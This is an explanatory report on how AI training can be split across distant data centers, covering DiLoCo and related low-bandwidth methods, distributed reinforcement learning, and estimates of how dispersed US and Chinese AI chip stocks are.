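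4. The sites average these changes in an all-reduce: Δ = (Δ₁ + … + Δ_M) ÷ M.
5. A second, "outer" optimizer treats Δ as if it were a gradient and uses it to update θ. Every site starts the next round from the result.

The outer optimizer has momentum, so it carries over part of the movement from earlier rounds. Suppose a parameter starts the round at 10, and two sites move it to 9.0 and 9.4. Plain averaging would set it to 9.2. If earlier rounds also lowered this parameter, the outer optimizer would typically set it below 9.2. Momentum produces much better models than plain averaging.

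In the original experiments, DiLoCo with eight workers performed as well as synchronous training while communicating 500 times less. The models were small, with about a billion parameters at most.

### A trillion parameters over a thin link

In the two-site example, synchronous training sends 2 TB each way in every 9-second step, or about 667,000 TB over the run. With H = 500, the sites exchange 2 TB once every 75 minutes, for a total of about 1,300 TB. The table gives the share of time the chips spend computing if they stop and wait for each exchange. It doesn't account for any reduction in how much each step improves the model.

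| Link between the sites | Time per exchange | Synchronous | H = 30 | H = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 Mbit/s | 44 hours | Below 0.01% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 Gbit/s | 4.4 hours | 0.06% | 2% | 22% |
| 10 Gbit/s | 27 minutes | 0.6% | 14% | 74% |
| 100 Gbit/s | 2.7 minutes | 5% | 63% | 97% |
| 400 Gbit/s | 40 seconds | 18% | 87% | 99% |

A single 400 Gbit/s wavelength would therefore be enough for either DiLoCo setting, whereas an office internet line would still be far too slow.

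The basic method leaves the link idle during the H steps and then sends the whole update at once. Charles and colleagues simulated this for Llama 3.1 405B with 26-second steps. To keep the chips computing half the time, synchronous training needs 126.5 Gbit/s, while DiLoCo with H = 300 needs 0.7 Gbit/s, about 180 times less. To keep them computing 95 percent of the time, synchronous training needs 323.8 Gbit/s and DiLoCo needs 13.3 Gbit/s, only 24 times less.

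### Sending the model in pieces

*Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) addresses this problem by dividing the parameters into fragments and exchanging them at different times. The sites continue training while each fragment is in transit.

Suppose the trillion-parameter model has 250 fragments of 8 gigabytes each. Every two steps, or 18 seconds, the sites start exchanging another fragment, so they still exchange each one once every 500 steps. A link of 3.6 Gbit/s could carry this traffic without the chips having to stop.

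The overlap has a small drawback. By the time a site receives the combined version of a fragment, it has already trained its own version for a few more steps. It can blend the two versions, or it can replace its own and lose the changes made in those steps. Short overlaps hardly affect model quality.

### Compressing the updates

Sites can also send fewer bits. Quantization rounds each entry, for example from 16 bits to 4. Sparsification sends only the largest entries.

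Error feedback keeps the omitted changes from being lost. Each site stores the difference between the update it computed and the one it sent, then adds this difference to its next update. If an entry changes by 0.3 in every round and the cutoff is 1, the site sends nothing for three rounds and then 1.2 in the fourth. Sites usually shrink the stored amount slightly each round so that old changes don't dominate.

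The most aggressive large-scale example is Covenant-72B, a model that volunteers trained over the internet. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes dividing each update into blocks of 4,096 entries and sending only the 64 largest in each block. Each entry sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 for its position, so a block shrinks from 131,072 bits (at 32 bits per entry) to 896. That is 146 times smaller, or 73 times smaller than with the 16-bit entries in the two-site example.

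It is less clear how far updates can be compressed without error feedback. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), by Douillard, Rush and colleagues at Google, reports tests on a 2-billion-parameter model. Cutting updates from 16 bits per value to 4 raised the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts new text, by only 0.09 percent. The loss rose by 32 percent at 2 bits and by 83 percent at 1 bit. Covenant-72B worked with 2-bit values, which suggests that error feedback helps a great deal, although the two systems differ in other ways.

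Rounding errors can also build up. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated four sites that trained a tiny 22,000-parameter network through a central hub. With 4-bit updates, the loss was 1.8 percent higher than with a perfect link after 40 rounds and 86 percent higher after 640. The hub kept an exact version of the model while the sites received a rounded one. When the hub applied the same rounded update as the sites, the penalty disappeared.

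The next table compares the average bandwidth that the two-site example would need in each direction if the traffic were spread evenly.

| Method | Steps between exchanges | Bandwidth |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronous, exchanging during the backward pass | 1 | 2.7 Tbit/s |
| Fragments, 16 bits per entry | 30 | 59 Gbit/s |
| Fragments, 4 bits per entry | 30 | 15 Gbit/s |
| Fragments, 16 bits per entry | 500 | 3.6 Gbit/s |
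| Fragments, 4 bits per entry | 500 | 0.9 Gbit/s |
| Covenant-72B's compression | 30 | 0.8 Gbit/s |

Covenant-72B's method loses some of its advantage when there are many sites. Different sites select different entries, so every site downloads the updates of all the others instead of a single total. With 50 sites, each would have to download at about 40 Gbit/s.

### Sites that need not wait for each other

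In both DiLoCo and its streaming version, a slow or broken site can hold up the rest. Decoupled DiLoCo, which Google published in April 2026, removes this constraint. Each site trains at its own pace and sends fragments to a central program that runs on ordinary processors. The program waits for a minimum number of sites, which can be as low as one, then gives the others a short grace period to catch up. It combines the fragments it has received, giving more weight to sites that have processed more text, and sends the result to every site. A site that has been offline for a long time copies the current model from another site and rejoins.

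Google's best-known figures for this method come from *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), which reports that training across eight data centers requires 0.84 Gbit/s of bandwidth, compared with 198 Gbit/s for data parallelism. Both figures come from a simulation of a 5-billion-parameter model with one-second steps, and they are the bandwidths at which the chips compute 95 percent of the time. The lower figure also assumes 4-bit updates. With 16-bit updates it rises to 3.3 Gbit/s, so compression contributes a factor of four, and most of the saving comes from exchanging fragments of the model rarely and while the chips compute.

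Google also reports a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, so that some chip failed about every 26 seconds. Decoupled DiLoCo reached 88 percent useful time, compared with 27 percent for data parallelism that stops completely after each failure. Data parallelism that continues without the failed chips, as in the Gemini 2.5 run, reached 58 percent.

| Simulated chips | Data parallelism, stopping at each failure | Data parallelism, dropping failed chips | Decoupled DiLoCo, eight groups |
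|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 72% | 88% | 98% |
| 1.2 million | 27% | 58% | 88% |

The first row is more relevant to a state with 100,000 chips. The gain there over the better alternative is useful but much smaller, at 10 percentage points.

Google also tested the method on real networks, training a 12-billion-parameter model with eight groups of chips in four US regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. The run was about as fast as one with all eight groups in the same data center, and more than 20 times as fast as data parallelism over the same links. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* acknowledges that the second comparison is somewhat contrived, since a company planning a large synchronous run would reserve more bandwidth. The first comparison matters more here because it shows that a state could run this method over ordinary connections between data centers, at least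 for a model of this size.

Two other experiments are relevant to national chip stocks. In one, Google mixed two generations of its chips, and the slowest groups ran at least 18 percent slower than the fastest. Waiting for every group left the chips idle 16 percent of the time. Combining updates as soon as any group finished kept all the chips busy but produced a clearly worse model. Adding the grace period restored the quality without idling the chips. In the other experiment, groups of chips joined and left during the run without harming the model. A state could therefore start training at its best-connected sites and add others as their links became ready.

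The resulting models were about as good as those from ordinary data-parallel training. A 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 percent on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 percent for data parallelism. Google notes that Acker and colleagues got a worse result in 2025 when they applied a version of DiLoCo to a small chatbot. Their model lagged behind an ordinarily trained one from the start, and later fine-tuning did not close the gap. Good results may therefore depend on careful tuning.

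Other researchers are trying to avoid using a central program. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) lets copies of the model differ slightly after each exchange instead of making them identical. This greatly reduced waiting, and the models learned about as well as they did with DiLoCo, or slightly worse.

### How the penalty changes with size and number of copies

Charles and colleagues ran the most systematic study of how DiLoCo affects model quality. They trained models of seven sizes, from 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters, on 20 tokens per parameter. For each size, they compared data parallelism with DiLoCo using one, two, four or eight copies and H = 30. They searched for the best learning rates and batch size in every case, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the differences. They then used the patterns they found to choose settings for models with 4 billion and 10 billion parameters.

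The table shows the change in loss relative to data parallelism. Positive numbers mean a worse model.

| Parameters | 1 copy | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | −0.1% | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | −0.3% | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.4% | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 4 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.2% | Not tested |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | −0.2% | +0.3% | Not tested |

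DiLoCo's results worsened as the number of model copies increased, but less so for larger models. With one copy, DiLoCo did slightly better than data parallelism. There is nothing to exchange in that case, so the improvement comes from the outer optimizer alone. With two copies, DiLoCo was slightly better than data parallelism only at 2.4 billion parameters and above.

In the study's fit for data parallelism, lowering the loss by 1 percent takes about 23 percent more compute. The penalty for eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters is therefore like having about a fifth fewer chips, and the penalty for four copies at 10 billion parameters is like having about 6 percent fewer.

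Results at the two largest sizes give some reason to doubt that the penalty vanishes at frontier scale. The simplest curves fitted to the smaller models imply that four copies should overtake data parallelism at roughly 4 billion parameters. They still had not at 10 billion, where the penalty was no smaller than at 2.4 billion. The difference is small, and less thorough tuning of the largest models may explain it.

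Epoch AI uses the same study to estimate how much extra compute many copies would need. Going from one copy to eight is like dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the trend continued, 50 copies would need about 2.1 times as much compute as a single cluster, a pooling efficiency of 47 percent, and 10,000 copies would need six times as much. These estimates may be too pessimistic for large models because they ignore the improvement with model size, but no experiment in the study had more than eight copies.

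A state with 50 sites could join nearby sites with fast fiber, train synchronously within each region, and use DiLoCo only between regions. It would then need one DiLoCo copy per region instead of one per site. With five regions, Epoch AI's trend implies an efficiency of about 73 percent, though the results for four copies at 10 billion parameters suggest it could be above 90 percent.

In tests with 1 to 300 steps between exchanges (H), the loss was highest at H = 1 but otherwise rose as exchanges became rarer. The rise was smaller for larger models. DiLoCo also worked well with larger batches than data parallelism did, so a run could take fewer steps and therefore need fewer exchanges.

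### Runs over the internet

Companies with large data centers and participants in community projects are both interested in these methods. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* distinguishes the companies' multi-site runs from community projects, in which many participants contribute chips over the internet and no one controls them all. Community projects usually have much worse links than a state would, so they are a demanding test of low-communication training.

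The table compares the three largest runs with two models trained in ordinary clusters. The compute figures assume six operations per parameter per token. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Where trained | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
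| Consilience | Internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| K2 Diamond | One cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | One cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

Covenant-72B was the largest such run when Lidin and colleagues described it in March 2026. Up to 20 participants contributed at any time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. Anyone could join, so the organizers tested each update for signs of cheating before including it. A state using its own chips would not have to do this. Participants trained for 20 minutes (30 steps), then spent 70 seconds exchanging updates, so they were computing 94.5 percent of the time. The figure was about 82 percent for INTELLECT-1, a much smaller model.

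The bandwidth used to achieve the 94.5 percent figure is uncertain. Lidin and colleagues give limits of 500 Mbit/s for downloads and 110 Mbit/s for uploads. An update of 72 billion 32-bit parameters, compressed 146 times, is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading the updates of 19 other participants at 500 Mbit/s would take 10 minutes, not the stated 70 seconds. Finishing in 70 seconds would require about 4 Gbit/s, which suggests that the actual connections were faster or that the units are wrong. This weakens the claim that home internet speeds are enough, but not the case for pooling, since a state could easily provide 4 Gbit/s between data centers.

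Covenant-72B performed about as well as the two models trained in clusters. It scored slightly higher than both on MMLU but lower on some tests of common sense, such as HellaSwag, where it scored 80.6 percent and Llama 2 70B scored 84.3. These results show that DiLoCo can produce a competent model with 72 billion parameters, but not how much quality is lost by communicating infrequently, because the models were also trained on different text. Developers have learned to select better text since Llama 2 came out in 2023, which could hide such a loss.

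### The distance to the frontier

Training Covenant-72B took about half the 10^24 FLOP threshold that Scher and colleagues propose. Training Grok 4 took about 1,000 times as much compute as Covenant-72B, and the trillion-parameter run in the two-site example would take about 250 times as much.

In a December 2025 survey of more than 100 papers, Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs over the internet had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier models. If both trends continued, internet runs would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips. Based on past volunteer computing projects and Bitcoin, it estimates that the networks behind these runs could grow by a factor of 30 to 3,000.

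That obstacle doesn't apply to a state that already owns the chips. Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet likely to be technically feasible, because developers can combine several ways of saving bandwidth that they have so far mostly used separately. The large gap in scale between internet training runs and frontier runs is therefore weak evidence that a state couldn't pool its chips.

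### Drift, memory and untested scale

Model copies that train separately drift apart, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) treats this loss as a tradeoff for DiLoCo's less frequent communication. Google's engineers found that the changes from different sites were nearly at right angles to one another. The average of M such changes of equal length is only about 1/√M as long as each one, so with 16 sites it shrinks to about a quarter. The engineers partly solved this by averaging the lengths and directions separately. For 16 sites, that raised the average score on text benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.5 percent, about the same as with eight sites.

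Memory is a harder constraint for small sites. In DiLoCo, each site must hold the whole model, and training with AdamW typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter. A trillion parameters need 16 TB, the memory of 200 H100s, plus room for activations. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need at least 560 H100s. A site with 100 chips could not join either run on its own, and a site with 10,000 would be too small for Epoch AI's hypothetical 72-trillion-parameter model.

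Developers have begun to get around this by splitting one copy of the model among several sites. DiLoCoX, a variant described in Import AI's *100b distributed training run; decentralized robots; AI myths* (2025), splits a 107-billion-parameter model this way. The company Pluralis compresses the activations that pass between pipeline stages by up to 100 times and has trained an 8-billion-parameter model with this method. If this compression worked for the trillion-parameter model, splitting that model between two sites would take about 27 Gbit/s each way instead of 2.7 Tbit/s. Splitting is also easier with wider models, because doubling a model's width doubles the activations but quadruples the computation.

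The largest gap in the evidence is that nobody has shown that copies of a trillion-parameter model can drift apart for as long as H = 500 requires without harming the model. The run would process 30 billion tokens between exchanges, compared with about 200 million for Covenant-72B, and would have fewer than 700 exchanges in total. A state could reduce this risk by choosing H = 30, which would still need only 15 to 59 Gbit/s of bandwidth.

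Developers reply that none of these limits is fundamental. Pluralis' *Decentralized Training Looms* says there is "no core technical blocker" to training over the internet, although the company has a business interest in that conclusion. Google's engineers argue that their method compares best with ordinary training at the largest scales, where hardware fails most often and bandwidth is hardest to provide. They have tested quality only up to 9 billion parameters, so their claim is a reasonable extrapolation that has not yet been demonstrated.

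A state could use these methods only until better links are ready. DiLoCo produces an ordinary set of parameters, so engineers should be able to begin with infrequent exchanges over existing lines and switch to synchronous training later. If the early phase went badly, the state would lose some computing time, but the chips would otherwise have sat idle while it waited for equipment.

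## Reinforcement learning across scattered sites

The methods described so far are for pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a large body of text. Frontier developers now follow it with a long stage of reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and learns from the results. Most of the chips in an RL run generate attempts using separate copies of the model, which don't need to communicate with one another. A single training run therefore no longer has to be one tightly connected job from start to finish. This helps a state with scattered chips more when RL makes up a larger share of its training.

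### Attempts and updates

One step of RL works as follows:

1. Copies of the model attempt a batch of tasks, such as math problems or programming jobs, usually several times each.
2. A program scores each attempt, for example by checking the answer or running tests on the code.
3. A separate group of chips, the trainer, computes a gradient that makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
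4. The trainer updates the parameters and sends them to the chips that generate attempts.

Suppose a model tries a problem 16 times and succeeds four times. If a success scores 1 and a failure 0, the average score is 0.25. A common method weights each attempt by its score minus the average, so each success gets +0.75 and each failure −0.25. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

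Generating attempts takes more chip time than learning from them. To generate each token, a chip has to reread the parameters from memory, and its arithmetic units are idle for much of that time. Discarding uninformative attempts means generating more to replace them.

In the simplest arrangement, the generating chips stop while the trainer updates the model. Asynchronous RL lets them keep generating with old parameters, often two to five steps out of date, according to Epoch AI, so both groups of chips can keep working while the new parameters cross a slow link.

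### What has to travel

Finished attempts are usually small files. *INTELLECT-3* (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025) describes a run with 4,096 attempts per step, each up to 65,536 tokens long. At 8 bytes per token, enough for the token and its probability, a batch of maximum-length attempts would be about 2 GB. A step took 25 minutes, so the trainer would receive an average of only about 11 Mbit/s.

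The parameters are much larger, taking up 2 TB for the trillion-parameter model in the two-site example. Sending a new copy every hour requires 2 TB × 8 ÷ 3,600 seconds, or about 4.4 Gbit/s to each site. Each site needs to receive only one copy, because the chips there can share it over their local network. In a test with a second data center, *TensorHub* (2026) used this approach to reduce the waiting time of the chips doing the generation by a factor of up to 19.

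The trainer can also send only the parameters that have changed. In an example from Fireworks AI, which runs models for other developers, a full copy was 1,024 GiB and the average update was 20.3 GiB, about 2 percent of the full copy. The table uses that ratio for the trillion-parameter model.

| New parameters every | Full copy | Changes only |
|---|---|---|
| Hour | 4.4 Gbit/s | 0.09 Gbit/s |
| 25 minutes | 11 Gbit/s | 0.2 Gbit/s |
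| 10 minutes | 27 Gbit/s | 0.5 Gbit/s |

Synchronous pretraining of the same model took 2.7 Tbit/s in the two-site example, even with full overlap.

*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that in models of up to 7 billion parameters, about 99 percent of the 16-bit values stayed the same from one step to the next. The gradient is nonzero for nearly every parameter, but RL uses very small steps, typically about 0.000003. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the parameters in which these small movements add up. In the 16-bit format that the generating chips use, a parameter of 0.01 changes only when it has moved by about 0.00004, which takes about 13 steps in the same direction.

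This compression is lossless, so each site ends up with exactly the parameters a full copy would have given it. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports similar compression, of up to about 100 times. Pretraining benefits much less because its steps are typically about 100 times larger.

For mixture-of-experts models, attempts can take more bandwidth than updates. Tiny numerical differences can cause the trainer to route tokens to different experts from those that produced an attempt, so some developers record which experts were used for each token and send the record with the attempt. With 60 expert layers and eight experts per token in each, the record takes about a kilobyte per token. A full batch like the one above would then be about 260 GB instead of 2 GB, and the trainer would receive 1.4 Gbit/s in total, which is still easy to carry between data centers.

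### Systems that generate attempts elsewhere

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) used volunteers' machines around the world to generate attempts for a central trainer. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested smaller models over ordinary links between regions. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes the largest documented case, a coding model from the software company Cursor.

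| System | Parameters | Where chips generated attempts | Data per update | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Volunteers' machines | 62 GB, sent in 14 minutes at 0.59 Gbit/s | Math score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 |
| AuroraRL | 4–14 billion | Up to four regions, with links of 1–10 Gbit/s | About 0.2 GB for an 8-billion-parameter model | At best, within 9% of the speed of one data center |
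| Composer 2 | 1.04 trillion | Clusters in the US and Europe | "A handful of gigabytes" | Score on Cursor's own coding test rose from 36.0 to 61.3 |

INTELLECT-2 shows that the logistics work. Each training step took about 22 minutes, so the 14-minute transfer caused little waiting, though the attempts were generated with parameters at least two steps old. The gains in ability were small, which Jaghouar and colleagues attribute to the starting model's extensive earlier RL.

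Composer 2 is stronger evidence because the model was much larger and improved much more, although some of the improvement came from additional pretraining. The trainer uploaded each set of changes to cloud storage, and every cluster downloaded it independently, so no cluster needed a direct connection to the trainer. Fireworks AI, which ran the generating clusters, says a new version reached all of them within a few minutes. Fireworks sells this service, but Cursor describes the design the same way.

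AuroraRL gives the best measurement of pooling efficiency, about 91 percent in the most favorable case. It also matches each site's share of the work to the speed of its chips and network link, which would suit a national stock of mixed chips. However, the models were far below frontier size.

INTELLECT-3 was trained on a single cluster of 512 H200 chips. Reinforcement learning used 60 of its eight-chip servers, 44 to generate attempts and 16 to train the model. If the 44 servers had been in another city, sending all 106 billion parameters to them once per step would have required only about 1.1 Gbit/s of bandwidth.

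### Small sites and a large trainer

A site that only generates attempts needs much less memory than one that trains. The trillion-parameter model fits in the memory of 25 H100s at 16 bits per parameter, and 32 would leave room for the attempts in progress. Training it takes at least 200 H100s. Sites too small to train a copy of the model with DiLoCo could therefore still generate attempts for RL.

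The trainer is harder to place. At INTELLECT-3's proportions, a state with 100,000 chips would devote about 27,000 to the trainer. If the chips were spread across 50 sites with 2,000 each, the trainer would have to span 14 of them.

Even so, RL makes this easier than pretraining does, because updates are less frequent. Suppose each step lasts 25 minutes and ends with one update. Averaging a 2 TB gradient around a ring of 14 sites at 400 Gbit/s would take about 75 seconds, or 5 percent of the step. With eight updates per step, as in INTELLECT-2, the total would be about 10 minutes, and the state would want faster links or a low-communication method. Miahi and Belilovsky adapted DiLoCo to RL and found that sending only the changes large enough to matter cut DiLoCo's traffic by a further factor of 17, while matching ordinary DiLoCo's results on four small models.

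### How much of frontier training is reinforcement learning

Leading companies rarely publish how they divide compute between pretraining and RL. Cursor has released one of the few specific figures, for Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2. besthub.dev's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that 85 percent of the model's compute went to Cursor's own training and RL, and 15 percent to the Chinese models it started from. The 85 percent includes further pretraining, so RL alone used less than that. Composer 2.5 may also be a poor guide to general frontier models, because it is a specialized coding model built on another company's work.

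Other evidence suggests that RL is important but doesn't measure its share. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same pretrained model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from later training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) compares the resources now needed for the stages after pretraining to those needed for pretraining in early 2023. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer has said most Claude models released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, but that figure is a total that doesn't separate out RL.

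The share may not keep growing. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling RL gives poor returns, because it takes 10,000 times more RL compute to match the benefit of letting a finished model think 100 times longer. Epoch AI replies that the data behind this comparison are thin.

Estimates in FLOP also understate how long RL occupies the chips. For its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips reach 5 to 20 percent of peak speed in RL and 15 to 35 percent in pretraining. At the midpoints of these ranges, if half of a model's training FLOP went to RL, RL would take two-thirds of the chip time.

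Generating attempts takes roughly three-quarters of the chip time in RL, judging by INTELLECT-3. If RL accounts for half of all chip time, about 37 percent of the total needs no tight connection between sites. The figure is 15 percent if RL accounts for a fifth, and 60 percent if it accounts for four-fifths. Public evidence doesn't rule out any of these three cases.

Synthetic data would add to this share. Developers increasingly train models on text that other models have generated. The copies generating it don't need new parameters, because their model stays the same. Twenty trillion tokens, enough to pretrain the trillion-parameter model, would be about 80 TB. Collecting them from all sites over 60 days would require only 0.12 Gbit/s.

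Generating a token takes about a third as many operations as training a model of the same size on it. If a dense trillion-parameter model generated all the text for a successor of the same size, generation would add about a third to the FLOP of pretraining and more than a third to the chip time. Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a future 10-gigawatt project to go to synthetic data and RL attempts, and treats pure pretraining as the worst case for scattered chips.

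Reinforcement learning (RL) workloads can considerably reduce the time a project loses by scattering its chips across sites. Suppose pretraining and RL would each take 50 days in one cluster, and scattered chips have a pooling efficiency of 50 percent in pretraining and 91 percent in RL. The whole project would take 155 days, compared with 200 if both stages ran at 50 percent.

### Old parameters and long attempts

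The example assumes that RL works as well with scattered chips as in one cluster, which depends partly on how old the parameters are. In a preliminary test for INTELLECT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters learned just as well from attempts made with parameters up to four steps old. Senghaas and colleagues tried a delay of eight steps with two algorithms, and the rewards collapsed under one of them. Fireworks AI calls out-of-date parameters "a real tradeoff".

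Long attempts make the problem worse. At 50 tokens per second, an attempt of 200,000 tokens takes more than an hour. If new parameters arrive every 10 minutes, the model changes six times before the attempt ends. INTELLECT-3's software loaded new parameters during attempts and discarded any attempt that involved more than eight versions. Without mid-attempt updates, each step took more than twice as long. Long attempts are also inefficient to learn from in any cluster, because one score at the end gives little information about which of hundreds of decisions helped. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes addressing this by adding hints at specific points in an attempt.

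A run can also fail because the software that generates attempts and the software that trains on them can assign different probabilities to the same token, even with identical parameters. Senghaas and colleagues found that these mismatches could crash a run after several days unless the trainer ignored the tokens with the largest ones. Using several types of chips might increase the mismatches, although INTELLECT-2 worked with a variety of volunteers' machines.

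Programming tasks also need ordinary servers where the model can run and test its code. Cursor used hundreds of thousands of small virtual machines per cluster, spread over four regions. A country with large cloud data centers would probably have enough of these servers.

### The need for a pretrained model

RL can't replace pretraining. It reinforces successful attempts, so the model must already succeed some of the time. Cursor's researchers gave a 30-billion-parameter model three different amounts of extra pretraining, then put each version through the same RL run. The versions that predicted code better after pretraining also earned higher rewards after RL.

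Cursor made Composer 2 and 2.5 by further training an existing Chinese model. It is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute. It plans to use Colossus 2, a data center with the equivalent of a million H100s.

A state that already has a strong pretrained model could start with RL, but any other state would have to pretrain one first. During pretraining, sites with poor network links could generate synthetic data with an older model but could do little else to speed up the run.

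## How scattered national chip stocks are

Most AI chips in the United States and China are outside each country's largest site. The largest US site has about 12 times the computing power of the largest Chinese site that Epoch AI has documented, so dispersal would limit China much more. But public data on China are far less complete, and the country may have larger sites that nobody outside it has identified.

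### Measures of dispersal

The number of data centers in a country is a poor guide to how scattered its chips are. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* describes plans for 39 sites, mostly in the western regions of Xinjiang and Qinghai. One site would get about 80,500 of the chips, leaving the other 38 with an average of about 900 each. A state with only these chips could train at the largest site and give up 30 percent of its computing power.

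Four measures are more informative:

- **Largest-site share:** the percentage of the country's computing power at its largest site, or 70 percent in this example.
- **Sites to reach half:** the smallest number of sites that together have half of the computing power, which is one here.
- **Distance:** how far apart the main sites are.
- **Chip mix:** how many types of chip the country has, and what share the most common type makes up.

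The absolute size of the largest site also matters, because a small share of a very large national stock can be enough chips for a frontier run.

Most of the figures below come from Epoch AI, which counts buildings as one site if they have the same owner or operator and are close together, usually within 10 km. These buildings may not share a network, so the figures can overstate how well connected the chips are. Epoch AI also compares chips at 8-bit precision instead of 16-bit, but this usually makes little difference.

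### The United States

Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 99 large sites, most of them American. The five largest are all in the United States.

| Site | Owner | State | H100-equivalents | Power for computing equipment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Tennessee | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | Texas | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | Indiana | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
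| Prometheus | Meta | Ohio | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | Georgia | 769,000 | 636 MW |

These five account for 28 percent of the power capacity of the 99 sites. Their share of all US chips is smaller because the database misses many sites. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity on December 3, 2026, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. Sites under 100 megawatts are the most likely to be missing.

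A rough estimate of the US stock takes three steps:

1. The 99 sites have 15.7 gigawatts. If they all had as much computing power per megawatt as the top five, they would have about 17 million H100-equivalents.
2. At 46 percent coverage, the world would have about 37 million.
3. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, which would be about 27 million.

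On this estimate, Colossus 2 has 5 to 6 percent of the US stock, and the five largest sites have 18 percent. Uncertainty about coverage alone widens the range for Colossus 2 to 4 to 9 percent. Its true share may be toward the upper end, because older sites probably have less computing power per megawatt. Reaching half of the US stock would take at least 17 sites, even if the next 12 were as large as Fairwater Atlanta.

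An older study shows how missing sites can make chips look more concentrated than they are. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) recorded US systems totaling 850,000 H100-equivalents as of March 2025. The original Colossus had 200,000 chips, or 24 percent of that total. But the dataset covered only 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. If US coverage was similar, Colossus's true share was 2 to 5 percent.

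The five largest sites are roughly 350 to 1,750 km apart in a straight line. Four mainly use Nvidia chips, while the fifth, Amazon's, uses the company's own Trainium chips. But the United States would not need to connect them for most training runs. Running at 40 percent of its peak speed, Colossus 2 alone could repeat Grok 4's training run in about ten days.

US sites are also growing quickly. In November 2025, 13 large US sites had a combined 2.5 million or so H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. The five largest together now have almost twice that.

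### China

The largest Chinese site for which Epoch AI has published an estimate is a campus in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, owned by the data center company VNET. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) puts it at 123,000 H100-equivalents, in Huawei Ascend 910C chips that may belong to ByteDance. Huawei's site at Horinger, also in Inner Mongolia, has 81,000, up from 19,000 in early 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). It uses a mix of Ascend 910B and 910C chips. Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* (2026) estimates 32,000 for a site with Nvidia H20s in neighboring Hebei province.

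China's total stock is harder to estimate. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counted chips from every known source and estimated 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. A separate estimate, based on what Chinese companies need to train and run their models, gave nearly the same number. Chinese companies rent about 1 million of these abroad, which leaves 1.8 million in China. Epoch AI's figure for China, about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power, would imply up to 3.7 million by late 2026.

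| Measure | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stock in the country (H100-equivalents) | About 27 million | 1.8–3.7 million |
| Largest known site | 1,475,000 | 123,000 |
| Its share of the stock | 5–6% | 3–7% |
| Sites to reach half | At least 17 | At least 8–15, if none is larger than Ulanqab |
| Distance between the sites named here | 350–1,750 km | 130–260 km |

The Chinese and American chip stocks look about equally dispersed by share, but the important difference is their absolute size. At the 30 percent of peak speed that Huawei has reported for training, the Ulanqab site would need about five months to repeat Grok 4's run. China would therefore gain much more from pooling than the United States. The three Chinese sites are fairly close together, so linking them would be easier than linking the five American ones.

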